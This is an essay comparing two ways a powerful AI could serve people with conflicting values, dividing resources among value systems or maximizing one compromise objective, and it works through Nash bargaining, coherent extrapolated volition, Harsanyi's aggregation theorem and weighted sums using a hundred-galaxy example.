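# Dividing Resources among Value Systems or Optimizing a Single Compromise

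## Two ways to serve people whose values differ

Dividing resources among value systems and optimizing a single compromise are two ways to act on behalf of people who disagree about what is good. Writers on advanced AI discuss this choice when they imagine a system that decides how humanity uses very large amounts of resources, including other galaxies, and ask whose wishes it should follow. One answer is that it should follow each person's *extrapolated volition*, which is what she would want if she knew more, thought longer and reasoned better, rather than what she wants now. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known proposal of this kind, an AI would roughly act where everyone's extrapolated wishes agree.

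Suppose an AI has correctly worked out the extrapolated volition of several people, and the results conflict. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes two camps that could disagree in this way. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitat. Neither camp has to be wrong about the facts. Each holds a *value system*, a settled view of which outcomes are better than others, and the AI still has to decide what happens to the land.

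Careful reflection might resolve such conflicts. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that extrapolating from their own brain would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating from everyone's, partly because they would themselves prefer a process that takes everyone into account. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are much less hopeful in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay published by Forethought in August 2025. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could end up much further apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even if two people both came to accept classical utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, they would still have to agree on what wellbeing is, which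 experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. They might also disagree about how to reflect, for instance about how much weight to give first intuitions against the simplicity of a theory.

This argument is strongest if there are no moral facts that people could discover by reflecting. If there are such facts, people might come to hold the same moral beliefs and still not care to act on them. The commenter's prediction could also be true of some people and false of others, and even if only a few people still disagreed, the AI would have a decision to make.

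### Shares, a single goal, or shares with trade

*Division* gives each value system its own share of resources to use as that system prefers. The ecologists would get some planets and keep them wild, and the welfarists would get others to use as they liked. A *blended objective* is one goal, built from all the value systems, that governs the use of all resources. An AI with a blended objective would use all the planets in whatever way scores best on the combined goal, without assigning any of them to a particular group.

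The two designs can produce the same physical arrangement, since an AI with a combined goal may well conclude that half the planets should be wild and half should not. But under division, the welfarists decide how to use their planets, even where another use would score higher on the combined goal.

Tomasik considers a choice that factions would make just before humanity sends out its first self-replicating probes. They could each receive a different portion of the universe to expand into, or they could agree on a "compromise payload" to spread everywhere. He thinks this is the easiest time to choose because later negotiation would be so slow. A signal from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster would need 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre. The payload has the practical advantage that no faction can cheat by colonizing more than its fair share. But any agreement made at the start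 depends on minds that keep their goals intact for billions of years, and Tomasik doubts that anyone could guarantee this.

A third arrangement, between division and a blended objective, gives each value system a share and then lets its holders trade. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) examines a similar arrangement within one person. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines an agent for each theory, gives each agent resources in proportion to her confidence in its theory, and does what the agents would agree on after bargaining. Between people, an exchange that makes the world better according to each party's moral view is called a *moral trade*. Traders could in principle agree on a joint plan for everything, perhaps the same one that optimizing a blended objective would produce, but any of them can refuse and keep what they have.

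### Putting a number on an outcome

To compare these arrangements we need some way to say how well an outcome does on a value system. The usual tool is *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is on that system. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, a short paper that became the starting point for the mathematics of bargaining, derives such numbers from preferences between uncertain prospects. His Mr. Smith may be expecting a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. If Smith can rank all such prospects, and his ranking is consistent in a few ways (when he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, he also prefers X to Z), then some function *u* puts them in the same order and obeys the rule

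*u*(*p*A + (1 − *p*)B) = *p* *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) *u*(B),

where the left side stands for a chance *p* of getting A and otherwise B. The numbers therefore carry strength of preference as well as order. Say an ecologist thinks that saving only the large animals is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of saving everything and a 40% chance of saving nothing. On a scale where nothing scores 0 and everything scores 100, saving the large animals scores 60.

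The ends of the scale are a convention. Nash points out that if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. So if an outcome scores 60 for the ecologist and 30 for the welfarist, we can't infer from the scores which of them cares more. Some moral views can't be represented by a function of this kind at all. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*, notes that a view may provide no way to compare certain pairs of prospects.

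How best to serve people whose values differ depends heavily on how utility grows with resources. On *linear values*, twice the resources yield twice the value, without limit, and each parcel of resources adds to the total whatever happens elsewhere. Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. On linear values, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible if the other galaxies were put to no very good use. *Satiable values* are almost fully satisfied by a small amount of resources. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten for backup, which would take far less than a galaxy.

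Many values fall elsewhere. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* discusses logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Value grows more slowly as wealth increases, but it never stops growing. Tomasik also considers an agent for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter in reach, this agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting all of it, worth *M*²/2 in expectation, to a guaranteed half, worth *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

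Most people hold several values, which differ in how quickly extra resources satisfy them. Forethought observes that self-interested wants are typically satisfied quickly, while altruistic ones are satisfied slowly or never. So as someone becomes unimaginably rich, a growing share of her spending should go to whichever want is slowest to be satisfied. That want may not be altruistic, since she might simply like owning galaxies. But this shift in spending gives some reason to take linear values seriously at cosmic scale, even though few people today seem to live by them.

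### Finding a bargain

The remaining tools concern two value systems at once. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if no agreement is reached.

Tomasik works through both with his two camps. He scores total defeat at 0 and total victory at 100 for each camp and, as an illustration, supposes that the frontier follows the curve *d* = 100 − *w*²/100, where *w* is the welfarists' utility and *d* is the ecologists'. The curve bulges outward because each camp can start by conceding what matters most to the other and least to itself. The ecologists, for instance, could give up insects first, which they might miss less than big, majestic animals. If talks fail, the camps fight and the winner takes everything. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point is 20 for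 the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists.

Many points on the frontier are better than that for both camps, so something has to select among them. Nash's answer is the *Nash product*, the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which his bargaining solution makes as large as possible. A few rows from Tomasik's calculation show how it behaves:

| Welfarists' utility | Ecologists' utility | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Nash product |
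|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 28 | 92.16 | 8 | 12.16 | 97.28 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

The product vanishes when either side gains nothing and peaks in between, near the row where the welfarists get 34. (Calculus puts the exact peak at 33⅓.)

Nash derives the rule of multiplying the gains from three conditions on a fair bargain. No other available outcome may be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetrical, both must get the same. And if the parties would choose some outcome from a large set of options, they must still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Because the units of utility are arbitrary, we can rescale both parties' utilities so that the outcome with the largest product scores 1 for each. No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If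 one did, a lottery between it and the outcome at (1, 1) could give a product above 1, but 1 is the largest product available. The whole set of options therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with the point (1, 1) on its edge. The first two conditions require the parties to choose (1, 1) from that square, so the third requires them to choose it from the options that are really available.

The method doesn't require comparing one party's feelings with the other's, because doubling all of the ecologists' numbers doubles every product and leaves the winner the same. But it depends heavily on the disagreement point. Tomasik accepts as unavoidable that the stronger side gets more when the alternative to agreement is a fight. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about splitting the cosmos between ordinary and more exotic values, starts from equal division instead. That seems a natural fallback for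 an AI meant to serve several people, since none of them has to win a fight first, though choosing a different fallback can produce a different bargain.

How good a bargain two value systems can reach depends on the values themselves. Two systems are *resource-compatible* if both can be almost fully satisfied from the same stock of resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* stresses that this can hold even when the best use of the resources on one view is mostly worthless on the other. The egoist with her handful of copies is compatible with someone who wants to turn the universe into paperclips, provided he leaves her a planet. Tomasik's two camps are only partly compatible. On his curve, the best outcome that treats them equally gives each about 62 out of 100, which is better than 50 but far from full satisfaction. *Stratified Utopia* calls compatibility contingent because it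 depends on the values people turn out to hold.

### A hundred galaxies

As a baseline, suppose there are 100 galaxies and two value systems, A and B. Each system assigns a galaxy a value of 1 if it is put to that system's preferred use and 0 otherwise. If *a* galaxies go to A's use and *b* to B's, the two utilities are *a* and *b*. Since *a* + *b* cannot exceed 100, the Pareto frontier is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100).

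Equal division gives each system 50. No arrangement gives both more than 50, because that would take more than 100 galaxies. If equal division is the disagreement point, there are no joint gains for the Nash product to maximize, because one side loses every galaxy the other gains. Nash treated only situations in which both parties could gain. Suppose instead that all the galaxies stay empty unless the parties agree. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), the product *a*(100 − *a*) is largest at *a* = 50, and a blended objective that maximizes it gives the same even split.

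A coin toss for all 100 galaxies also gives each side 50 in expectation. Tomasik makes the same point about a paperclip maximizer with twice the power of a staple maximizer. Both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third and a winner-takes-all contest at those odds.

This deadlock depends on four assumptions. First, both value systems are linear, so the fiftieth galaxy is worth as much as the first. Second, no use of a galaxy serves both systems, even in part. Third, all galaxies are alike, although Forethought expects that real groups might prize different things, such as habitable rocky planets or resources close to home. Fourth, neither system attaches any weight to what the other does with its share, so by A's standards a galaxy devoted to B is exactly as good as an empty one. Each of the eight cases below changes at least one of these assumptions.

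## Coherent extrapolated volition: acting where people would agree

The deadlock over the hundred galaxies arises because A and B still want different things even after reflecting. An AI could avoid part of the problem by acting only where people would agree after reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal of this kind for a superintelligent AI. He expected the document to be out of date after a few weeks, and he changed his mind about part of it after two days.

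### From one person's volition to everyone's

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. There is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. We can find it by adding one missing fact, but to find out what Fred would want a superintelligent AI to do, we need to imagine a much more developed Fred. Yudkowsky says the AI should model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

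Fred might reject even a strong desire if he became the person he wishes he were. Suppose he plans to kill Steve only because he hates him, though he says he is protecting other people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he wishes he hated nobody. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. The AI also models people as growing up together, so it predicts how they would influence one another rather than what each would conclude alone.

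The AI extrapolates the volition of every living human and gives its programmers no more weight than anyone else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, defends limiting the group to living humans partly because that boundary is simple for people to agree on in advance. The calculation doesn't include volitions for animals or the dead, but the AI would still protect animals if that followed from the volitions of living people.

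Yudkowsky describes the reliability of an extrapolation with three quantities. *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI can't know or compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred now. At a short distance, he would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the explanation incomprehensible. Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

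### How much agreement the AI needs

*Coherence*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that show little spread or muddle on the question, without strong disagreement from others. It rises as more people agree and as their wishes rest on stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if each side's weight were the number of people times the strength of their preference, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much per person as the 60% to win.

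Yudkowsky's AI would need a lot of agreement to steer humanity into one narrow range of futures, but only a little to rule a narrow range out. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken the case for acting more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

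He never says what percentage of people must agree. He comes closest when discussing how detailed the AI's models of people need to be. If the AI were 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, he thinks that might be enough for it to design its own successor.

Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky had doubts about them. A rule that requires compromise is almost impossible to remove, because people would have to compromise about removing it. He therefore reclassified the rules on coherence as features of a pleasant society that humanity might choose, and said they might or might not belong in the AI's starting design. So the document describes in some detail how to weigh agreement, but Yudkowsky wasn't firmly committed to the method even when he published it.

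### Where volitions do not cohere

When people disagree, Yudkowsky mainly wants the AI to hold back. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Readers often asked him how the procedure forces volitions to cohere, and he replied that it doesn't. Humanity may turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense. The programmers can try a few variations, such as extrapolating further or changing the order of the steps, but if those fail, the AI should give no answer.

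Arbital distinguishes disagreement on some questions from disagreement on all of them. People might agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. If it can't find agreement even about the machine, its designers have probably defined volition badly and should rethink the definition. Arbital also gives an analogy in which two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a juice that both like. Failing that, she should find one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind much, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide who wins. Arbital uses the coin flip to illustrate what it means to help a group, but doesn't make it a rule for the AI.

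Neither text recommends individual shares as the fallback. Yudkowsky considers an AI that gives every individual their own wish, but rejects it as a starting design. If the AI began by dividing the world among individuals, nobody could later revise the divisions, whereas a collective process could still decide to divide. Some people might also fare badly on their own. A six-month-old baby's volition might include no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that followed it strictly might turn the baby into a bizarre super-infant. But Yudkowsky accepts that individual volition would make sense as a final arrangement. People could end up with separate shares if their volitions cohered on that, which might happen even if they agreed on little else.

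The later account, on Arbital, allows for bargaining. Coherence is not necessarily a majority vote, and one way to weigh volitions is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views negotiate and can use their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. (A 2023 note includes a warning against using a random chance of dictatorship as the starting point for the negotiations.) A small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could then prevent it, because few other people would gain much from it. Each person has a share of influence over one joint plan, not a share of the resources to use as she likes, so the model is closer to a blended objective than to division.

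When Yudkowsky defines coherence in the 2004 document, he denies that the majority simply wins. He is less consistent when a reader objects that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He calls this a real possibility and speaks of a majority vote. He won't write a bill of rights into the starting design because he expects he would get some of the rights wrong. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it.

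Arbital proposes a more elaborate check, in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would approve or reject the result of extrapolating all of humanity's volition. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would act unilaterally and with no concern for others. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. This might help if most people agreed on something terrible, but it doesn't tell the AI what to do when people don't agree.

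Equal division does come up in an unsigned reader comment below the Arbital page. The commenter imagines becoming dictator of the world and wanting to be fair, and says people would justifiably object both to dividing all resources equally among living people and to doing nothing. The commenter grants that economic growth may make the conflict unimportant for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also have wishes about the world as a whole, and those wishes compete for resources however much there is.

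This is a good objection to leaving disputed questions alone, because doing so is neutral only when people already have a way to settle them. Someone can choose her own topping because she has her own pizza, but nobody owns the other galaxies yet. If the AI doesn't intervene, they will go to whoever arrives first or stay empty.

### Ten people and three questions

Suppose ten people have equal claims on the hundred galaxies, their values are linear, and an AI has extrapolated all ten volitions correctly. We can compare how it would decide three questions under Yudkowsky's coherence rule, majority rule, and equal shares of ten galaxies each.

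| Question | Coherence rule | Majority rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a machine that turns galaxies into paperclips? Nine say yes, one says no | Stop it | Stop it | One person may run it in 10 galaxies |
| Cities or wilderness? Seven want cities, three want wilderness | Depends on strength of feeling | Cities in all 100 | Cities in 70, wilderness in 30 |
| Libraries or gardens? Five want libraries, five want gardens | Neither | A tie | Libraries in 50, gardens in 50 |

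The paperclip machine poses a problem for equal shares. If it stays inside its owner's ten galaxies, the other nine people keep their full shares, but if it spreads, they could lose everything. Division therefore works only if some rule against spreading binds everyone. The coherence rule is well suited to providing one, because nearly everyone agrees that the machine shouldn't spread, and the AI only has to prevent it from doing so.

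The coherence rule gives no definite answer to the question about cities. If the seven care deeply and the three are muddled, the AI builds cities. If numbers and strength multiply, the three cancel out the seven when they care 2⅓ times as much, and a smaller ratio is enough if opposition counts for more than support. If everyone cares equally and clearly, 70% agreement is probably too little for the AI to fill every galaxy with cities, but three people are also too few for it to ban cities everywhere, so it does neither.

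How much the three dissenters keep then depends on what happens after the AI stands back. If nobody else can build in the galaxies, all 100 stay wild, and the three get everything they wanted. If the seven can build there themselves, the three may keep nothing. Under majority rule they certainly keep nothing. Forethought worries about this because a majority can ban things that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. Its present-day example is the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Under equal shares the dissenters keep 30 wild galaxies, however strongly they feel.

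In the example of libraries and gardens, restraint is worse for everyone than an even split, which would give each of the ten people 50 galaxies of the kind they want. If the AI leaves all the galaxies empty, everyone gets 0, so this option is not on the Pareto frontier. Under majority rule, the vote is tied, and if one person changed her mind, the side she joined would get all 100 galaxies.

But all ten people would prefer the even split to emptiness. An AI that looked for agreement on how to settle the dispute, and not only on libraries, might find that they agree on the even split. It would still have to justify 50 to 50, since each side would prefer 60 to 40 in its own favour, and that division also gives both sides more than nothing.

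### Would reflection bring people together?

How often an AI would face such splits depends on how reflection would change people's views. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to hope that it would bring them closer together. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, and these should shrink as people learn more. Others come from mistakes in reasoning, or from impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks that kind wishes tend to reinforce each other, while hostile ones cancel out. In his example, the wishes of Belfast's Catholics and Protestants conflict because they hate each other, but those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because they love everyone.

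Forethought grants much of this. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a superintelligent adviser could help them find out who is right. It could also point out errors that each would recognize at once. Over the past few centuries, many societies have moved towards similar views on slavery, the status of women and democracy. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

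But much of today's agreement concerns instrumental goods, which people want because they help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both favour good health, but only as a means. As technology improves, each can design lives much more precisely around what they ultimately value. The most pleasant life possible might be a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second person might see little value in. Forethought imagines both of them working down a list of improvements to the world, starting with curable diseases and extreme poverty. They agree for a long time, but eventually the best future for one rules out the best future for the other.

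Social pressure also makes people look more alike than they might be after free reflection. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought suggests that other moral convergence may have similar causes, such as the needs of trade or of an industrial economy, which may not last. There is also some doubt that moral views are converging. A 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which Forethought cites but hasn't vetted, found that Western countries and others grew further apart over 40 years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality.

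Forethought's comparison of reflection to a long walk can be expressed mathematically. If two views start at the same point and wander randomly and independently, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. They would also be about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the starting point.

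This model largely assumes its conclusion, because if people's steps are independent, a good argument can't move everyone in the same direction. It also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's proposal very well, since his AI would model people who grow up together and influence each other. But people who influence each other may still not agree. Forethought expects people to choose different AI advisers, and some to alter their own minds or even stop being biological, so their reasoning might start from less and less common ground.

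I think the argument from free parameters is the hardest to answer. A free parameter is a choice that facts and logic leave open.

Forethought points to many of these within ethics, such as which goods matter besides wellbeing, how to trade them off, and the exact rate at which more of a good adds less value. Others concern reflection itself. People have to decide how to resolve contradictions in what they want, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far from their present views they are willing to go. Knowing more and thinking faster don't settle any of this. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) raises a related worry about the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. He thinks there may be no determinate answer to what that version would value, and doubts that its values can serve as an authoritative standard without strong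 empirical assumptions.

Some of Forethought's other reasons for pessimism matter less under Yudkowsky's proposal. People may not be interested in what they would conclude after a million years of reflection, or may refuse to act on it. Yudkowsky would have the AI do the reflecting for them. But conclusions that surprising are also far from people's current views, and he wants that distance to count against positive action. Even if views converged after enough reflection, the agreement might be too distant for the AI to do much with it.

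Several people who commented on Forethought's argument expected that, after reflection, they would simply want others to get what they want. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old who is confident of staying best friends with a classmate forever. The comparison seems a little harsh, since many people already care to some extent about others getting what they want. But even if ten people all wished each other well, five might want to use a galaxy for libraries and five for gardens. Their goodwill might lead them to share it fairly, but they would still need to work out what a fair division was.

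### What agreement leaves undecided

If the ten people agree about how to use 90 of the hundred galaxies, the choice between dividing and blending affects only the other ten, but if they agree about just one, the choice affects 99. The things people are most likely to agree on, such as survival, good health and an end to poverty, are urgent but take few resources. An AI could provide all of them and still have nearly all of the 20 billion reachable galaxies left, with no agreement on how to use them. If value increases linearly with resources, almost all the value at stake lies in those galaxies.

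Yudkowsky might not see this as a defect. He guesses that people would want the AI to give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave them to decide their own future. They would then have to choose for themselves whether to divide resources among their value systems or optimize a single compromise, and the less they agreed on, the more would depend on that choice.

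## Two nations building one AI: maximizing a weighted sum

Two governments might face this choice before any AI can help them with it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, that could build one extremely powerful AI together. They want different things, so they first have to agree on what the AI will pursue. If they can't, each may build its own AI instead, and a race between them would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. The shared objective has to be attractive enough that neither nation would rather build its own AI.

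One obvious proposal is to give each nation's utility a weight and have the AI maximize the total. If the nations are A and B, the objective is

*U* = *w*ᴬ*u*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ*u*ᴮ,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. This is a blended objective in its simplest form, and the negotiators would only have to settle one number, since A's weight fixes B's.

### Why a sum?

The best argument for this proposal is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he showed that a group has to rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three assumptions hold.

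The first two are that each member's ranking of uncertain prospects follows expected utility theory, and that the group's ranking does too. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists the theory's four axioms. Any two prospects must be comparable, and the ranking must be transitive. If one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of some third prospect to both must not change which is better (independence). No prospect may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

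The third assumption connects the group's preferences to those of its members. In Harsanyi's version, if every member is indifferent between two prospects, the group is indifferent too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger principle, Ex-Ante Pareto, which adds that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Harsanyi's version allows negative weights, so an AI could satisfy it while working against B.

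The hundred galaxies show why these assumptions lead to a sum. Suppose each nation's utility is the number of galaxies that go to its preferred use, and the AI has to compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives each nation 50 galaxies and tails leaves all 100 empty. In the second, heads gives A 50 galaxies and tails gives B 50, with the other 50 empty either way. The nations win or lose together in the first toss, while exactly one of them wins in the second. But each nation has a 50% chance of 50 galaxies in both, so each is indifferent between them, and the AI has to be indifferent as well. Since it ranks gambles by their expected utility,

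½*U*(50, 50) + ½*U*(0, 0) = ½*U*(50, 0) + ½*U*(0, 50).

If we set the value of empty galaxies to zero, the value of serving both nations equals the value of serving A alone plus the value of serving B alone. The AI can't add a bonus for serving both or a penalty for leaving one out.

The remaining step is to find how much the AI values A's galaxies. A is indifferent between 25 galaxies for certain and a 50% chance of 50. If B gets nothing in either case, the AI must be indifferent too, so it values A's 25 galaxies half as much as A's 50. In general, the value it puts on A's galaxies is A's utility multiplied by a constant, which is A's weight. The same goes for B, and adding the two values gives a weighted sum of the nations' utilities.

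Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give essentially this argument, with fruit in place of galaxies. The argument assumes that any outcome for one party can occur alongside any outcome for the other, at least within some range. Harsanyi relied on this assumption too, but didn't state it until 1992. The theorem still holds without it, though the proof needs more algebra and several sets of weights may fit.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about coherent extrapolated volition, argues that readers who dislike adding up utilities should learn to accept it, because an AI that does anything else might make a choice that is bad for every member of the population.

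Suppose, for example, that both nations have linear values, but the AI's designers want to protect the loser and have it maximize √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of galaxies the nations get. The nations can run separate settlement programmes, which waste so much on duplicate equipment that each nation ends up with 40 galaxies, or they can toss a coin for a single programme that gives the winner all 100. Both nations prefer the toss, because each expects 50 galaxies from it. But the AI scores the separate programmes at 2√40, or about 12.6, and the toss at √100, or 10, so it chooses the separate programmes.

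The post's author argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that people's utility functions already account for this aversion. If the nations in the example were averse to risk over galaxies, the square roots would belong in their utilities. They would then prefer 40 galaxies for certain, and an AI maximizing the sum of their utilities would choose the same.

I find this persuasive as an objection to designers who add their own taste for equality, but the theorem depends on its assumptions. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that several critics, including the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, doubted whether a ranking of what is better overall has to obey the axioms of expected utility, even if one person's preferences should. If two people have equal claims to something only one of them can have, it seems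 fairer to toss a coin than to give it to one of them outright. But if the AI weights them equally, a sum of utilities gives both procedures the same score.

### Who gets the galaxies

Now suppose the nations accept a weighted sum and agree on weights of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, perhaps because A supplied slightly more of the hardware. If values are linear and A gets *a* galaxies, the total is

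0.51*a* + 0.49(100 − *a*) = 49 + 0.02*a*.

Every galaxy that the AI moves from B to A adds 0.02 to the weighted sum, so it moves them all. A gets 100 galaxies and B gets none. If the weights were exactly equal, the weighted sum would be 50 however the AI divided the galaxies, so an even split would tie with giving everything to A or to B.

The result is very different if each nation's utility is the square root of its galaxies. The weighted sum is then largest when one more galaxy would add the same amount to it on either side, which happens when *a*/*b* = (0.51/0.49)², or about 1.08. A gets about 52 galaxies and B gets about 48. The Nash product gives an even split here, as it did with linear values when the galaxies would otherwise stay empty.

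| Objective | Linear utilities | Square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.51 and 0.49 | 100 to A, 0 to B | About 52 to A, 48 to B |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Every split ties | 50 each |
| Nash product | 50 each | 50 each |

So maximizing a single objective can itself require dividing resources. In the square-root case, the AI divides the galaxies without being told to give each nation a share, because a nation's first few galaxies are worth more than its last few.

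Whether a minority gets anything depends on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose A has weight 0.9 and B has weight 0.1. If utility is linear, B still gets nothing. If it is a square root, B gets about 1.2 galaxies. If it is logarithmic, B gets exactly 10, because maximizing a weighted sum of logarithms gives each side a share equal to its weight.

How much A's values have to level off before B gets its first galaxy depends on the weights. If both nations value their first galaxy equally, the AI gives B a galaxy only when A's hundredth galaxy is worth less than *w*ᴮ/*w*ᴬ of A's first. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, this fraction is about 96%, so a slight levelling off is enough. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A's hundredth galaxy has to be worth less than a ninth of its first.

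Critch recognizes that a weighted sum may give one side nothing. He points out that maximizing one player's utility and ignoring the other's is Pareto optimal, though no two nations would agree to it. He also notes that when part of the Pareto frontier is flat, as it is for linear values, the weights don't determine a single point on it. He suggests changing the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves. With equal weights, this would break the tie in favour of an even split. It wouldn't help B much at 0.51 to 0.49, where B still gets nothing if the change lowers the value of A's last galaxy by less than 4%.

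The Nash product protects B, but it isn't a weighted sum of the nations' utilities, so by Harsanyi's theorem an AI that maximizes it must violate one of his assumptions. Which one depends on how the AI treats gambles, as the earlier choice between 40 galaxies each and a coin toss for all 100 illustrates.

If the AI calculates the product for each outcome and then averages them, the toss scores 0, because one side always ends up with nothing. The separate programmes score 40 × 40 = 1,600, so the AI chooses them even though both nations prefer the toss.

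If the AI works out each nation's expected utility before multiplying, the toss scores 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the nations get what they want. Nash applied the rule this way, and he accepted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. But the AI then prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which violates independence. If it recalculated after the coin landed, it would get a product of zero and no longer prefer to honour the result, so its designers would have to make it keep to the original plan.

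### Whose units?

A weighted sum also requires a common unit, although the units of utility are arbitrary. Suppose we multiply B's utility by ten and keep the weights at 0.51 and 0.49. If the values are linear, the AI now maximizes 0.51*a* + 4.9*b*, so it gives all 100 galaxies to B. If they are square-root, B gets about 99. Maximizing the Nash product still gives each nation 50.

Nash's barter example illustrates the same problem. Bill and Jack have nine small goods between them and no money. In the bargain with the largest product of gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Maximizing the unweighted sum would leave the ball with Bill, who values it at 2 while Jack values it at 1. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which is a larger total but a smaller product.

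If we now multiply all of Jack's utilities by ten, which changes the units but neither man's preferences, the Nash bargain stays the same. But the sum is now largest when Jack gets everything except possibly the pen, which adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it. Bill started with goods worth 12 to him and would end up with 10 at most, so he would do better to refuse.

We could undo the change by dividing Jack's weight by ten, so a weight means nothing until someone fixes the units. Greaves points out that if we derive each person's utility only from that person's own ranking of gambles, a plain sum across people isn't well defined. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report Harsanyi's answer that a rational and impartial person has to act as if she could compare people's utilities, even when she lacks the evidence to do so objectively. Even if that is true, it doesn't help two nations that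 propose different comparisons.

The two nations could agree to score each side's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This is reasonably fair in the base example, where each galaxy is then worth 0.01 to either nation. But suppose B also thinks that a universe full of suffering would be worse than an empty one by as much as 900 galaxies put to its preferred use would be better. B's scale then covers the value of 1,000 galaxies instead of 100, so each galaxy is worth only 0.001 to B. With equal weights, A gets all 100 galaxies and B gets none, because B strongly dislikes an outcome that nobody has proposed.

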